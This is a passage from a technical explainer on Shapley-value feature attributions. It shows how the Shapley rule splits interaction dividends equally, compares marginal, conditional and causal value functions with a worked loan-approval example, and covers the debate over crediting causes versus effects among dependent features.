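# How Shapley attributions divide interactions between features, and what a causal graph changes

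## What is a Shapley attribution, and what counts as an interaction?

A Shapley attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a share of it. If a model predicts a patient's risk of stroke from age, blood pressure and smoking, the attribution is three numbers that add up to the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average predicted risk. Any such set of numbers, one per input feature, is called a feature attribution. The method is named after Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 worked out how much each person should get when several people earn money together. Machine-learning researchers later adopted his solution, and under the name SHAP it has become one of the most common ways to explain a model's predictions.

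Dividing a prediction among features is easy when each feature adds a fixed amount regardless of the other features' values. It is harder when two features matter only in combination, because neither has an amount of its own. Shapley's rule gives each of them half of the joint effect. Researchers disagree about whether that is right when one feature causes the other, for example when a degree leads to a well-paid job.

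### Dividing what a group earns

Shapley's problem belongs to the theory of cooperative games. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) defines such a game as a finite set N of players and a function v that assigns a number v(S) to every coalition, or group of players, S. The number v(S) is the coalition's worth, which is what its members can get without the other players. The empty coalition is worth nothing. The task is to divide v(N), the worth of all the players together, among the players.

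Imagine that the players walk into a room one at a time. Each arrival changes the worth of the group in the room, and that change is the newcomer's marginal contribution. It depends on who got there first. So Shapley's rule takes every possible order of arrival, counts all orders as equally likely, and pays each player the average of their marginal contributions. With n players, player i gets

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

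where the sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The fraction in front is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Serrano works through a parliament of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a law. One party has 35 seats and five smaller parties have 13 each. A coalition is worth 1 if it has a majority and 0 otherwise. If the large party joins first or second, the coalition is still short of a majority (at most 35 + 13 = 48). If it joins fifth or sixth, the coalition already has a majority without it (at least 4 × 13 = 52). The large party turns a losing coalition into a winning one only when it joins third or fourth, which happens in a third of all orders. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/3, and the five small parties share the remaining 2/3 equally, 2/15 each.

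Shapley did not simply propose this average. He wrote down conditions that a fair division ought to meet, and proved that only one rule meets them all. In their usual modern form there are four:

- Efficiency: the payments add up to v(N), so nothing is left over.
- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's payment in it is the sum of their payments in the two, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies the payments by the same constant.
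- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same payment.

The theorem is surprising because hardly anything in the list of axioms hints at marginal contributions or orders of arrival. Serrano regards additivity, the core of the linearity axiom, as the condition with the least ethical content; it mostly keeps the calculation simple. But the Shapley value can be derived without it. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young replaced additivity and the null-player axiom with the requirement that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games should get the same payoff in both. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this requirement again singles out the Shapley value. Symmetry, which appears in both lists, is the axiom that matters most when two players create something together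 that neither could create alone.

### From players to features

Several researchers had used Shapley's formula to explain predictions before Lundberg and Lee (2017) gave the idea its present form in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They noticed that six existing explanation methods all approximate the model around a particular input as a base value plus a fixed amount for each feature that is present. Lundberg and Lee asked for three properties. The amounts should add up to the model's output (local accuracy). An absent feature should get zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, that feature's amount should not fall (consistency). They proved that only the Shapley values have all three properties.

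When Shapley values are used to explain a model's output for one case, the players are that case's input features. The worth of a coalition, v(S), is the model's expected output when only the features in S are fixed to their actual values. So v(N) is the model's output for the case, with every feature fixed, and v(∅) is its average output, with none fixed. Because that average is usually not zero, the same Shapley formula divides v(N) − v(∅) among the features.

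The axioms also take on new meanings when applied to features, as Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) explain in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. Linearity means that the attribution for a weighted average of several models is the same weighted average of their attributions. The null-player axiom gives nothing to a feature with no connection to the output. Symmetry gives equal shares to features that are equally informative about the prediction. This seems harder to justify for features than for parties in a parliament, since two features can be equally informative because one of them produced the other.

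A small example makes the later arguments easier to check. A bank's model looks at two yes-or-no features of an applicant. A is 1 if the applicant has a degree, and B is 1 if the applicant has a well-paid job. Half of all applicants have a degree. Of those with a degree, 3/4 have a well-paid job; of those without, 1/4 do. The applicants therefore divide up like this:

| | Well-paid job (B = 1) | No well-paid job (B = 0) | Total |
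|---|---|---|---|
| Degree (A = 1) | 3/8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| No degree (A = 0) | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

The model approves a loan only if the applicant has both a degree and a well-paid job, so its output is f = A × B, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. The average output is 3/8. One applicant has both, so her output is 1, which leaves 1 − 3/8 = 5/8 to explain.

To apply Shapley's formula to her case, we need the worth of A alone, which is the expected output when the degree is fixed and the job is not. But the model can't run without a value for B, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't specify how to choose one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out that the proof starts from a value function that has already been chosen, and that this choice is often the most consequential one in the procedure.

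### Three ways to fill in a missing feature

The marginal value function draws the missing features from their ordinary joint distribution, as if the fixed values carried no information about them. The conditional value function draws them from the cases in which the fixed features have the values in question. The causal value function draws them from the distribution that would result if somebody set the fixed features to those values from outside. Writing X for a random case, x for the case to explain, and R for the features outside S:

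- marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]
- conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]
- causal: v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version. This version is hard to compute because it needs the distribution of every group of features given every other group, so they approximated it with the marginal version by assuming that the features are independent. The two versions agree when that assumption holds, but with dependent features the marginal version can run the model on unrealistic inputs. In Frye and colleagues' example from census data, it can combine "never married" from one person with "husband" from another.

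The "do" in the third version is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention. An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a variable from outside. This cuts the influence of the variable's usual causes, but the variable still affects whatever is downstream of it. A causal graph shows these relationships in a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, and with no cycles. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, its ancestors are all the variables upstream along the arrows, and its descendants are all those downstream. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a bike-rental service, where the season affects the temperature and the temperature affects how many people rent bikes. Observing that a day is warm makes it more likely that the day is in summer, but intervening to heat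 the whole city would not.

If the graph contains every common cause of the variables in it, the joint distribution is the product of each variable's probability given its parents. To calculate the distribution after an intervention, we remove the factor for the variable we intervene on and set that variable to its chosen value in the remaining factors.

Two variables can also be correlated without either affecting the other, if they share a cause. Heskes and colleagues mention obesity and sleep apnoea, which on one hypothesis share a genetic predisposition. If so, learning that a patient is obese raises the probability of sleep apnoea, but making the patient obese would not change that probability.

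Suppose that in the loan example a degree helps people get well-paid jobs, so the arrow runs from A to B, and that nothing else, such as family wealth, affects both. The joint distribution is P(A) × P(B given A). Setting A to 1 deletes the first factor, and B then equals 1 with probability 3/4. Setting B to 1 deletes the second factor, and A still equals 1 with probability 1/2, because giving people well-paid jobs does not change whether they have degrees. The model multiplies the two features, so the worth of one feature fixed at 1 is the probability that the other is also 1.

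| Value function | v(∅) | v(A) | v(B) | v(AB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Conditional | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Causal, with A → B | 3/8 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |

The degree and the job get different values only in the last row. The example's numbers are chosen so that swapping A and B changes neither the joint distribution nor the model, so any difference between the two features must come from the arrow. Two other graphs fit the same data. If the arrow ran the other way, 3/4 and 1/2 would change places. If a common cause accounted for the whole association, both would be 1/2, as in the marginal row.

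The word "interventional" can mislead, because much of the SHAP literature uses it for the marginal value function, which needs no causal graph of the real world. The usage goes back to Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), who distinguish a person's real features from the numbers typed into a program in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. Typing a different number into one field doesn't change the other fields, so an intervention on some of the program's inputs leaves the others with their ordinary distribution, as in the marginal version. Heskes and colleagues intervene on the real features instead, and call their version causal. Researchers disagree about which of the three versions to use, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the answer depends on what the explanation is for.

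### Two different things called interaction

In *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) say that two features interact when the effect of revealing both differs from the sum of the effects of revealing each separately. When effects are measured from the average output, this difference is v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅), called the dividend of the pair. It can be nonzero for two unrelated reasons.

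The first is synergy, where the model itself combines the features in a way that does not reduce to a sum. For example, a model might output 1 if two independent fair coins both show heads, and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 1/4. When both coins show heads, revealing either one alone raises the expected output to 1/2, a gain of 1/4. Revealing both raises it to 1, a gain of 3/4, which is 1/4 more than the sum of the separate gains. Because the coins are independent, this surplus must come from the model.

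The second is redundancy, where the features carry overlapping information. Janzing and colleagues give a minimal example. The model's output is the first feature, f = x1, and the second feature is an exact copy of the first, each being 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose both are 1. Under the conditional value function, revealing either feature raises the expected output from 1/2 to 1, and so does revealing both. The separate gains add up to 1 but the joint gain is only 1/2, so the dividend is −1/2, even though the model does not use the second feature and so cannot combine the two. Under the marginal value function the dividend is zero, because revealing the copy does not change the expected output.

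More generally, if a model is a sum of separate functions of its features, the marginal value function gives every pair a dividend of zero, however strongly the features depend on each other. A nonzero marginal dividend is therefore always evidence of synergy. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes what Shapley values leave unexplained as interactions in the model under the marginal value function, and as dependence between features under the conditional one. Its description of the conditional case is slightly too simple. The conditional value function equals the marginal one when features are independent, so it picks up synergy just as well, and it mixes synergy with dependence when they are not.

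The order in which features are added also affects synergy and redundancy in opposite ways. With the copied feature, whichever copy comes first gets the entire gain and the second adds nothing, a pattern that *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) uses to detect redundancy. With the two coins, the first adds 1/4 and the second adds 1/2. A rule that always puts causes before their effects will therefore give more credit to the cause when the features are redundant and to the effect when they are synergistic.

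For a single prediction, the sign of the dividend does not reliably show whether an interaction is synergy (positive) or redundancy (negative). Suppose a model outputs 1 when two independent coins differ and 0 when they match (the exclusive-or function, XOR). The dividend is +1/2 when the coins differ and −1/2 when they match, although there is no redundancy in either case. The problem gets worse with more features. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) study the three-feature version, in which the output is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1 and no pair has any effect without the third feature. They prove that some of the standard scores for pairs are zero, which hides the interaction, while others spread it over the pairs as values of +1/4 or −1/4.

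The sign means more when it measures how well features predict an outcome, averaged over a whole dataset, because extra knowledge cannot make predictions worse on average. Kelen and colleagues use the sign this way, but even then it shows only whether synergy or redundancy is larger. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) show this with two cases in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*. In the first, the outcome is X1 + X2, and the features are independent and normally distributed. Each feature accounts for half of the variance in the outcome, and together they account for all of it. In the second, the outcome also includes the product of the features multiplied by √6, and the features have a correlation of 0.5. The shares of variance are the same as in the first case because synergy and redundancy cancel exactly, so no calculation that starts from these shares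 can tell the two cases apart.

Correlation between features doesn't determine which kind of interaction is present either. Independent features can be synergistic, as the coins are, and *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* (2021) uses small constructed datasets to show that a stronger correlation between two features can accompany less redundancy about the outcome. Shapley values don't separate the two kinds, because they combine both into one number per feature. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, prove that SHAP cannot distinguish either kind of interaction. They suggest training a purely additive model on the same data and being wary of SHAP if that model predicts clearly worse than the original.

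The loan model contains both kinds. It multiplies its two features, which is synergy, and the features overlap, since three in four applicants have either both the degree and the job or neither. The size and sign of the interaction's share of the 5/8 depend on which value function from the table one uses.

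## Why does the Shapley value divide an interaction equally?

The Shapley formula divides an interaction between two features equally, whichever value function one chooses. It averages each feature's marginal contribution over all orders of arrival. The interaction counts toward whichever of the two features arrives later, and each arrives later in half of the orders.

### Dividends

Sets of any size have dividends, not only pairs. A set's dividend is the part of its worth that no smaller subset accounts for. Game theorists call these amounts Harsanyi dividends, after the economist John Harsanyi. The empty set's dividend is v(∅), a single feature's is v(1) − v(∅), and subtracting these smaller dividends from v(12) leaves the dividend of the pair. Writing d(S) for the dividend of S, the general rule is

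d(S) = v(S) − Σ d(T), summed over all T that are smaller subsets of S.

Substituting the rule into itself until only worths remain gives a formula of the inclusion-exclusion type:

d(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S, including S itself.

For three features this is d(123) = v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(∅).

In a committee of three that decides by majority, a coalition is worth 1 if it has at least two members and 0 otherwise. Each member has a dividend of 0 and each pair has a dividend of 1. The pairs' dividends sum to 3, but the whole committee is worth only 1, so the trio's dividend is −2.

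The dividends of all subsets of S sum to v(S), so the dividends contain the same information as the worths. *The Geometry of Cooperative Game Solutions* (2026) notes that each game has only one such decomposition.

### The last to arrive collects the dividend

A player's Shapley value is the sum of the dividends of all the sets that contain the player, each divided by the number of members in the set:

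φ(i) = Σ d(S) / |S|, summed over all S that contain i.

To prove this, we fix one order of arrival and let P be the group already in the room when player i arrives. The player's marginal contribution is v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P), and each of these worths is a sum of dividends. The dividends of the subsets of P appear in both sums and cancel. This leaves the dividends of the sets that i's arrival completes, which are the sets that contain i and whose other members are all in P.

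In any one order, the last member of a set S to arrive completes the set and is credited with its whole dividend, d(S). In a random order, each of the |S| members is equally likely to be last, so each is credited with d(S)/|S| on average. Adding these shares over all the sets that contain i gives the formula. The empty set has no members, so its dividend is not credited to any feature, and the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅) rather than v(N).

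The same result follows from the factorials in Shapley's formula, and *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games* (2025) proves the counting identity behind it. With three players, player 1 can complete the pair {1, 2} by arriving second, just after player 2 (probability 1/6), or by arriving third (probability 1/3). The total is 1/2, the same as without player 3.

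In the committee, each member belongs to two pairs and to the trio, and so receives 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/3 = 1/3.

### AND, OR and XOR

The smallest games with an interaction have two players. Suppose a player counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the coalition's worth is a logical function of these two values. The table also includes a game in which each player contributes 1/2 whether or not the other is present.

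| Game | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Dividend of the pair | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 and 0 |

In the AND game, neither player achieves anything alone, so the pair's dividend is the entire worth and each player gets half. In the OR game, either player is enough. Each player has a dividend of 1, and the pair has a dividend of −1 because the second arrival adds nothing, so each player gets 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. In the XOR game, the second arrival undoes what the first achieved, so the pair has a dividend of −2. Each player gets 1 − 1 = 0, even though each player changes the outcome in every order.

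The additive, AND and OR games have identical Shapley values, so a person who sees only "1/2 and 1/2" can't tell whether the players work independently, need each other or duplicate each other. With two players, each receives half the dividend, so it cancels when we subtract one Shapley value from the other, leaving φ(1) − φ(2) = v(1) − v(2). One player's Shapley value can therefore exceed the other's only if that player is worth more alone.

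The loss grows with the number of features, since ten features have 1,023 nonempty subsets, each with its own dividend, but only ten Shapley values. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, conclude that individual Shapley values can't show whether a model consists of separate effects or of complex interactions. They also computed the dividends of real models on small datasets, using the marginal value function. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, relied on interactions among many features to predict people's income. So did models that classify a case by the most similar known cases, and the latter tended to be less accurate than a model with no interactions. In models like these, a feature's Shapley value can be mostly fractions of dividends it shares with other features.

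The Shapley value divides a three-way interaction into thirds. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) use the product x1 × x2 × x3, with all three features equal to 1 and a missing feature counted as 0. Only the full set has a nonzero dividend, so the product rises from 0 to 1 when the last feature is added, and that feature gets all the credit. Each feature is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3 on average.

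Repeatedly halving an interaction can divide it unequally among the features. Deep SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, applies the Shapley value layer by layer. If the network first computes x1 × x2 and then multiplies the result by x3, Deep SHAP gives 1/2 to x3 and 1/2 to the intermediate product, which it then splits into 1/4 for x1 and 1/4 for x2. If the network computed x2 × x3 first, x1 would get the 1/2 instead. Sundararajan and Najmi object that these attributions depend on how the function is written.

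### The loan applicant

For the loan applicant, the marginal value function gives v(∅) = 3/8, v(A) = v(B) = 1/2 and v(AB) = 1, so the dividends are

- degree: 1/2 − 3/8 = 1/8
- job: 1/2 − 3/8 = 1/8
- degree and job together: 1 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 3/8 = 3/8

Each feature gets its own 1/8 plus half of the 3/8 interaction, which makes 5/16, and the two attributions add up to the full 5/8. Averaging over the two orders of arrival gives the same answer. If the degree comes first, it adds 1/8 and the job then adds 1/2. If the job comes first, it adds 1/8 and the degree then adds 1/2. Each feature therefore adds 5/16 on average.

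So the interaction makes up three fifths of what there is to explain. Its dividend, 3/8, is the share of applicants who have neither a degree nor a job. This follows from comparing the applicant with the other applicants one at a time, which Sundararajan and Najmi describe as drawing a random baseline and which amounts to using the marginal value function. If the other applicant has only a degree, the job accounts for the whole difference between refusal and approval. If the other has only a job, the degree accounts for it. If the other has both, there is no difference to explain. Only a comparison with someone who has neither produces an AND game, in which the bank would still refuse if just one feature changed. The degree gets half the credit in those comparisons and all of it in comparisons with the 1/8 of applicants who have only a job, so its attribution is (3/8 × 1/2) + (1/8 × 1) =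 5/16.

The association between the features affects this result even though the marginal value function doesn't use it when filling in a single missing feature. If degrees and well-paid jobs were just as common but independent, only 1/4 of applicants would have neither. The dividend would fall to 1/4, the average output would also be 1/4, and each feature would get 3/8.

### Dividing variance

An analyst may want to explain why a model's output varies across a population instead of explaining a single prediction. The worth of a set of features is then the variance in the output that the set explains, v(S) = Var(E[f(X) | X_S]). Equal division has an especially clear meaning in this setting if the features are independent.

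In that case there is a standard way to write f as a constant, plus one function of each feature, plus one function of each pair, and so on, such that all the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up. Call the variance of the term for S σ²(S). The variance that a set of features explains is the sum of σ²(T) over all its nonempty subsets T. Worths and dividends are related in exactly this way, so the σ² terms are the dividends of the game, and

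φ(i) = Σ σ²(S) / |S|, summed over all S that contain i.

The statistician Art Owen proved this in 2014. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) compares the result with two older measures of importance, the lower and upper Sobol' indices. The lower index counts only the variance a feature explains alone, and the upper index counts in full every term that involves the feature. The Shapley value always lies between them.

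The gap between a variable's lower and upper indices can be as large as the total variance. *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) gives the example of a product of two independent variables that are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. Knowing one variable does not help predict the product, so all the variance, which is 1, comes from their interaction. Each variable has a lower index of 0, an upper index of 1 and a Shapley value of 1/2. Only the Shapley values add up to the total variance, because the lower indices leave the interaction out and the upper indices count it twice.

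When features depend on each other, the Shapley value still divides each dividend equally, but a dividend is no longer necessarily a variance and can be negative. In the loan example, the output has a variance of 15/64. The degree alone explains 9/64, and so does the job. These sum to 18/64, which exceeds the total variance, so the pair's dividend is −3/64. Although the bank's rule is a pure product, the overlap between degrees and jobs slightly outweighs their synergy when averaged over all applicants. Splitting the dividend equally gives each feature a total of 15/128. Owen and Prieur point out that these Shapley shares of variance are never negative, even with dependent features, because learning one more feature cannot reduce the variance explained.

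### The case for equal shares

In the AND game, removing either player leaves a coalition worth nothing. Swapping the players' names changes none of the coalition worths, so a rule that uses only those worths has no basis for favouring either player. Giving one of them more requires a fact from outside the game, such as who started the project or who persuaded the other to join.

This argument covers only purely joint gains. *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) sets out the proof that extends it to all games. Take the AND game for a set S, in which a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of S and 0 otherwise. Players outside S contribute nothing, so they get nothing by the null-player axiom. The members of S are interchangeable, so they get equal amounts by symmetry, and those amounts add up to 1 by efficiency. Each member therefore gets 1/|S|. Apart from the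 worth of the empty set, any game is a sum of AND games, each multiplied by its dividend, so by linearity each dividend is split equally among the members of its set.

The proof fails without symmetry. Lundberg and Lee thought their other conditions already implied this axiom, but Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample, again using the product of three features. Suppose each feature is rarely 1 and the features are always added in the order x1, x2, x3. Then x3 gets nearly all the credit, yet this rule meets all of Lundberg and Lee's conditions. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* points out that any weighting of the orders meets them, provided that outside knowledge may influence the weights. Lundberg and Lee's theorem therefore singles out the Shapley values only if symmetry is added to its conditions.

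The equal split also depends on linearity. If one person earns 3 alone, another earns 1 alone, and together they earn 8, their dividend is 4 and the Shapley value gives them 5 and 3. The two aren't interchangeable, so symmetry doesn't require them to share the 4 equally. Dividing the 8 in proportion to their separate earnings would give them 6 and 2. This rule is efficient and pays equal earners equally, but it isn't linear.

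Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, argue that there is little reason in machine learning to insist on the Shapley axioms other than efficiency. They describe a large family of rules that divide each dividend among its features in any chosen proportions. The Shapley value is the rule in this family that always uses equal proportions. They also cite a proportional rule for variance that treats unused features better than the Shapley value does. In their example, the model adds two independent features and does not use a third, which is correlated with one of them. The Shapley value gives the unused feature some credit because of this correlation, while the proportional rule gives it none.

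Another argument for equal shares starts from the order in which players join. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". If nothing is known about the order, treating all orders as equally likely adds the fewest assumptions. Il Idrissi and colleagues make the same point using information theory, where the uniform distribution has the highest entropy. This argument no longer applies when something is known about the order, which leaves room for rules that place causes before their effects.

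Both arguments support equal division as a neutral rule when the game contains no further information. They don't show that half of the interaction comes from each feature. Kelen and colleagues doubt that synergy belongs to individual features. They see it as a property of the features being used together, which can't be cleanly attributed to any one of them.

### Symmetry is about v, not about f

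The symmetry axiom compares what players add to each coalition. In a feature attribution, those amounts come from the value function v, which depends on the data as well as the model f. Two features can therefore add different amounts even if f treats them identically.

Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that adds two independent features, f = x1 + x2. Each feature is either 1 or 2. The first is 2 with probability p and the second is 2 with probability q. When both are 2, revealing the first raises the expected output from 2 + p + q to 3 + q, a gain of 1 − p. Revealing the second instead raises it by 1 − q. The features don't interact, so these gains are their Shapley values. If p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, the first feature gets 0.1 and the second gets 0.9, although the model weights them equally and both equal 2. Sundararajan and Najmi call this a failure of symmetry.

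Janzing and colleagues reply that this result is expected. The attribution explains why the output differs from its average, and a value further from its own average contributes more to that difference. A value of 2 is unremarkable for a feature that is nearly always 2. The result doesn't violate any axiom either. Fixing the first feature at 2 gives a different expected output from fixing the second at 2, so v is not symmetric here. Because the features are independent, this holds for both the marginal and the conditional value function.

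They are right about the axiom, which concerns only v. Sundararajan and Najmi's broader warning still holds, though, because features can also be symmetric in v when the model treats them differently. In another of their examples, the model is f = y², which ignores the feature x. One very rare case has x = 5 and y = 5; in all other cases x is 1 and y is either 1 or 2, equally often. Under the conditional value function, learning either feature's value identifies the rare case and raises the expected output from about 2.5 to 25. The two features are therefore symmetric in v, and each gets half of the 22.5 increase, even though the model never uses x.

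A dividend is likewise a property of v and need not match any term in the model's formula. Il Idrissi and colleagues work through f = x1 + x2 + x1x2, where both features are standard normal. If the features are independent, the pair's dividend is x1x2, and the Shapley value gives each feature half of it. If the features have a correlation of 0.5 and both equal 1, the product still adds 1 to the output, but the dividend under the conditional value function is −1/2.

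In the loan example, the marginal and conditional value functions are symmetric, so the symmetry axiom requires the degree and the job to receive equal attributions. The causal value function is not symmetric, so the axiom allows their total attributions to differ, but the Shapley formula still gives each feature half of the pair's dividend.

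## Is equal division a mistake when one feature causes another?

When someone uploads an unauthorized copy of a video, the copy and the original predict viewers' responses equally well. A rule that treats equally informative features alike gives each half the credit. Gao and Zhao object that the original creator should get all of it. They also give the example of a television weather presenter who reads out a computer model's forecast. The two forecasts always agree, but only the model can forecast the weather.

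Frye and colleagues raise the same objection to the symmetry axiom. Apart from features irrelevant to the output, two features are equally informative in every context mostly when each one's value determines the other's, as with a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. If one feature causes and completely determines the other, "one might want to attribute all the importance" to the cause and none to the effect.

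In terms of dividends, this is an objection to how the Shapley value divides an overlap. Suppose feature A completely determines feature B. Once we know A, learning B adds nothing under the conditional value function, so v(AB) = v(A), and the pair's dividend simplifies to

d(AB) = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) = −[v(B) − v(∅)].

The interaction dividend is B's own dividend with the sign reversed. The Shapley value assigns half of it to each feature, so B's attribution is half of B's own dividend. If the whole interaction dividend were assigned to B, B would get zero and A would get the full v(AB) − v(∅), which is the result the objectors want.

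The interaction in these examples is pure redundancy, though, because either the original or the copy alone can do everything the two do together. Even if a copy deserves no credit, it doesn't follow that a cause should get the credit for an effect that requires both features.

### The loan example under conditioning

The loan example is harder because it contains both synergy and redundancy. The pair's dividend is 1 − 3/4 − 3/4 + 3/8 = −1/8 under the conditional value function, but it was 3/8 under the marginal one.

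| Value function | Degree's own dividend | Job's own dividend | Pair's dividend | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 5/16 |
| Conditional | 3/8 | 3/8 | −1/8 | 5/16 |

The interaction changes sign because, when we learn that the applicant has a degree, we can now also infer that she probably has a well-paid job. Much of the joint effect under the marginal value function therefore moves into the features' own dividends. The final attributions stay the same because the two features are symmetric under both value functions, so they split the same total of 5/8 equally.

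The two versions give different attributions for other applicants. Suppose an applicant has a degree but no well-paid job, so her output is 0, which is 3/8 below the average. The marginal value function attributes 1/16 to her degree and −7/16 to her lack of a well-paid job. With the conditional one, these are 3/16 and −9/16.

Every number in the table would stay the same if we reversed the arrow, so that employers pay for their well-paid staff to study. Both value functions depend only on the bank's rule and on the proportions of applicants in the four groups, which can be the same in either case.

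The effects of a policy would depend on which feature causes the other. Giving a degree to an applicant chosen at random would raise her chance of approval to 3/4 if degrees lead to jobs, but only to 1/2 if jobs lead to degrees. Attributing 5/16 to the degree in both cases won't suit someone who wants an attribution to reflect this difference.

### A person's features and a program's inputs

Janzing and colleagues reply that the arrow between degrees and jobs connects the wrong variables. The applicant's real degree may have helped her get her job, but the number in the bank's degree field has no effect on the number in the job field.

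They draw this as a causal graph with three layers. Each real feature has an arrow to the corresponding input, and each input has an arrow to the program's output. The real features may affect one another or share causes in any pattern, but no arrows connect the inputs to one another.

Janzing and colleagues measure an input's effect by intervening on the input without changing the person it describes. Setting the degree field to 1 cuts the arrow from the real degree to that field, while the job field still records the real job. This gives the marginal value function. Conditioning gives a different answer because the 1 in the degree field changes what we expect in the job field, so the degree field gets credit for some of the job field's effect.

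The only causal knowledge this calculation requires is that the inputs determine the output, which the bank knows because it runs the program. The bank doesn't need to know whether degrees lead to jobs, jobs lead to degrees or family wealth leads to both. On this view, reversing the arrow between the real features shouldn't change the attribution, because it doesn't change the program.

In this case, equal division is hard to fault on causal grounds. The bank's rule multiplies two inputs, neither of which causes the other, and swapping them leaves the product unchanged. Nothing in the program justifies giving either input more than half of the 3/8 that depends on both.

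Some programs do have arrows between their inputs. A bank's software might calculate an applicant's ratio of debt to income from two other fields, so changing the income also changes the ratio. *RelShap* (2026) gives a similar example, a linear model αX1 + βX2 in which X2 is a function of X1. Under the marginal value function, X2 gets β(b − 2.5), where b is the value of X2 in the case being explained and 2.5 is its average. *RelShap* changes the value function so that fixing X1 also fixes X2, while fixing X2 leaves X1 with its ordinary distribution.

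Half of the credit for X2 then moves to X1. X2 keeps the other half, even though it adds no information beyond X1, because the pair now has a dividend of −β(b − 2.5) and the Shapley formula assigns half of that to each feature. Including the causal arrow in the value function therefore isn't enough to give a fully determined feature zero credit.

### Credit for a feature the model never reads

Janzing and colleagues' main evidence against conditioning is the model f = x1, which does not use a second feature that is an exact copy of the first. When both features equal 1, conditioning on the copy adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/4. The original also gets 1/4. When both equal 0, each gets −1/4. Under the marginal value function, the copy always gets zero.

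This is the situation of the copied video. The marginal value function gives the original all the credit here, but only because the model uses the original. It credits whichever column the model uses, regardless of who made the video, so for the model f = x2 it would give all the credit to the copy.

The right attribution depends on the purpose of the explanation, as a change to the loan example shows. Suppose the bank stops considering degrees and approves everyone with a well-paid job, so that f = B. Half of applicants now get a loan, which leaves 1/2 to explain for an applicant with both a degree and a job. The marginal value function gives all of this to the job and none to the degree, while the conditional one gives 3/8 to the job and 1/8 to the degree.

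That 1/8 would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the bank uses degrees. Sundararajan and Najmi warn about this in fairness audits, and they found the same effect in data from 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used only three of the ten available measurements, yet the other seven received nonzero attributions under conditioning.

A different auditor might want to know whether the bank's decisions favour graduates, even if the program never reads the degree field. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the disagreement between these positions the "indirect influence debate". Some researchers want to credit features that act through a proxy, as when a lender uses neighbourhood in place of race. For them, the 1/8 is useful information. *True to the Model or True to the Data?*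 also presents conditioning as a way to detect such hidden dependence, but notes that simpler correlation checks could do this too.

Neither auditor learns whether the applicant's degree helped her get the loan. If degrees lead to jobs, it may well have helped. If jobs lead to degrees, it didn't, because the bank looks only at her job and the degree didn't affect that. The conditional value function gives the degree 1/8 in both cases. So although it reflects the relationships in the data, it doesn't distinguish cause from effect any better than the marginal one does.

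### Inputs that never occur

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditioning and used the marginal version only as an approximation. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treat the gap between the two as an error to correct. They argue that v(S) should resemble the model's output when we know only the features in S. Of all guesses based on those features, the conditional expectation has the smallest average squared error. Janzing and colleagues were replying in part to an earlier version of this work.

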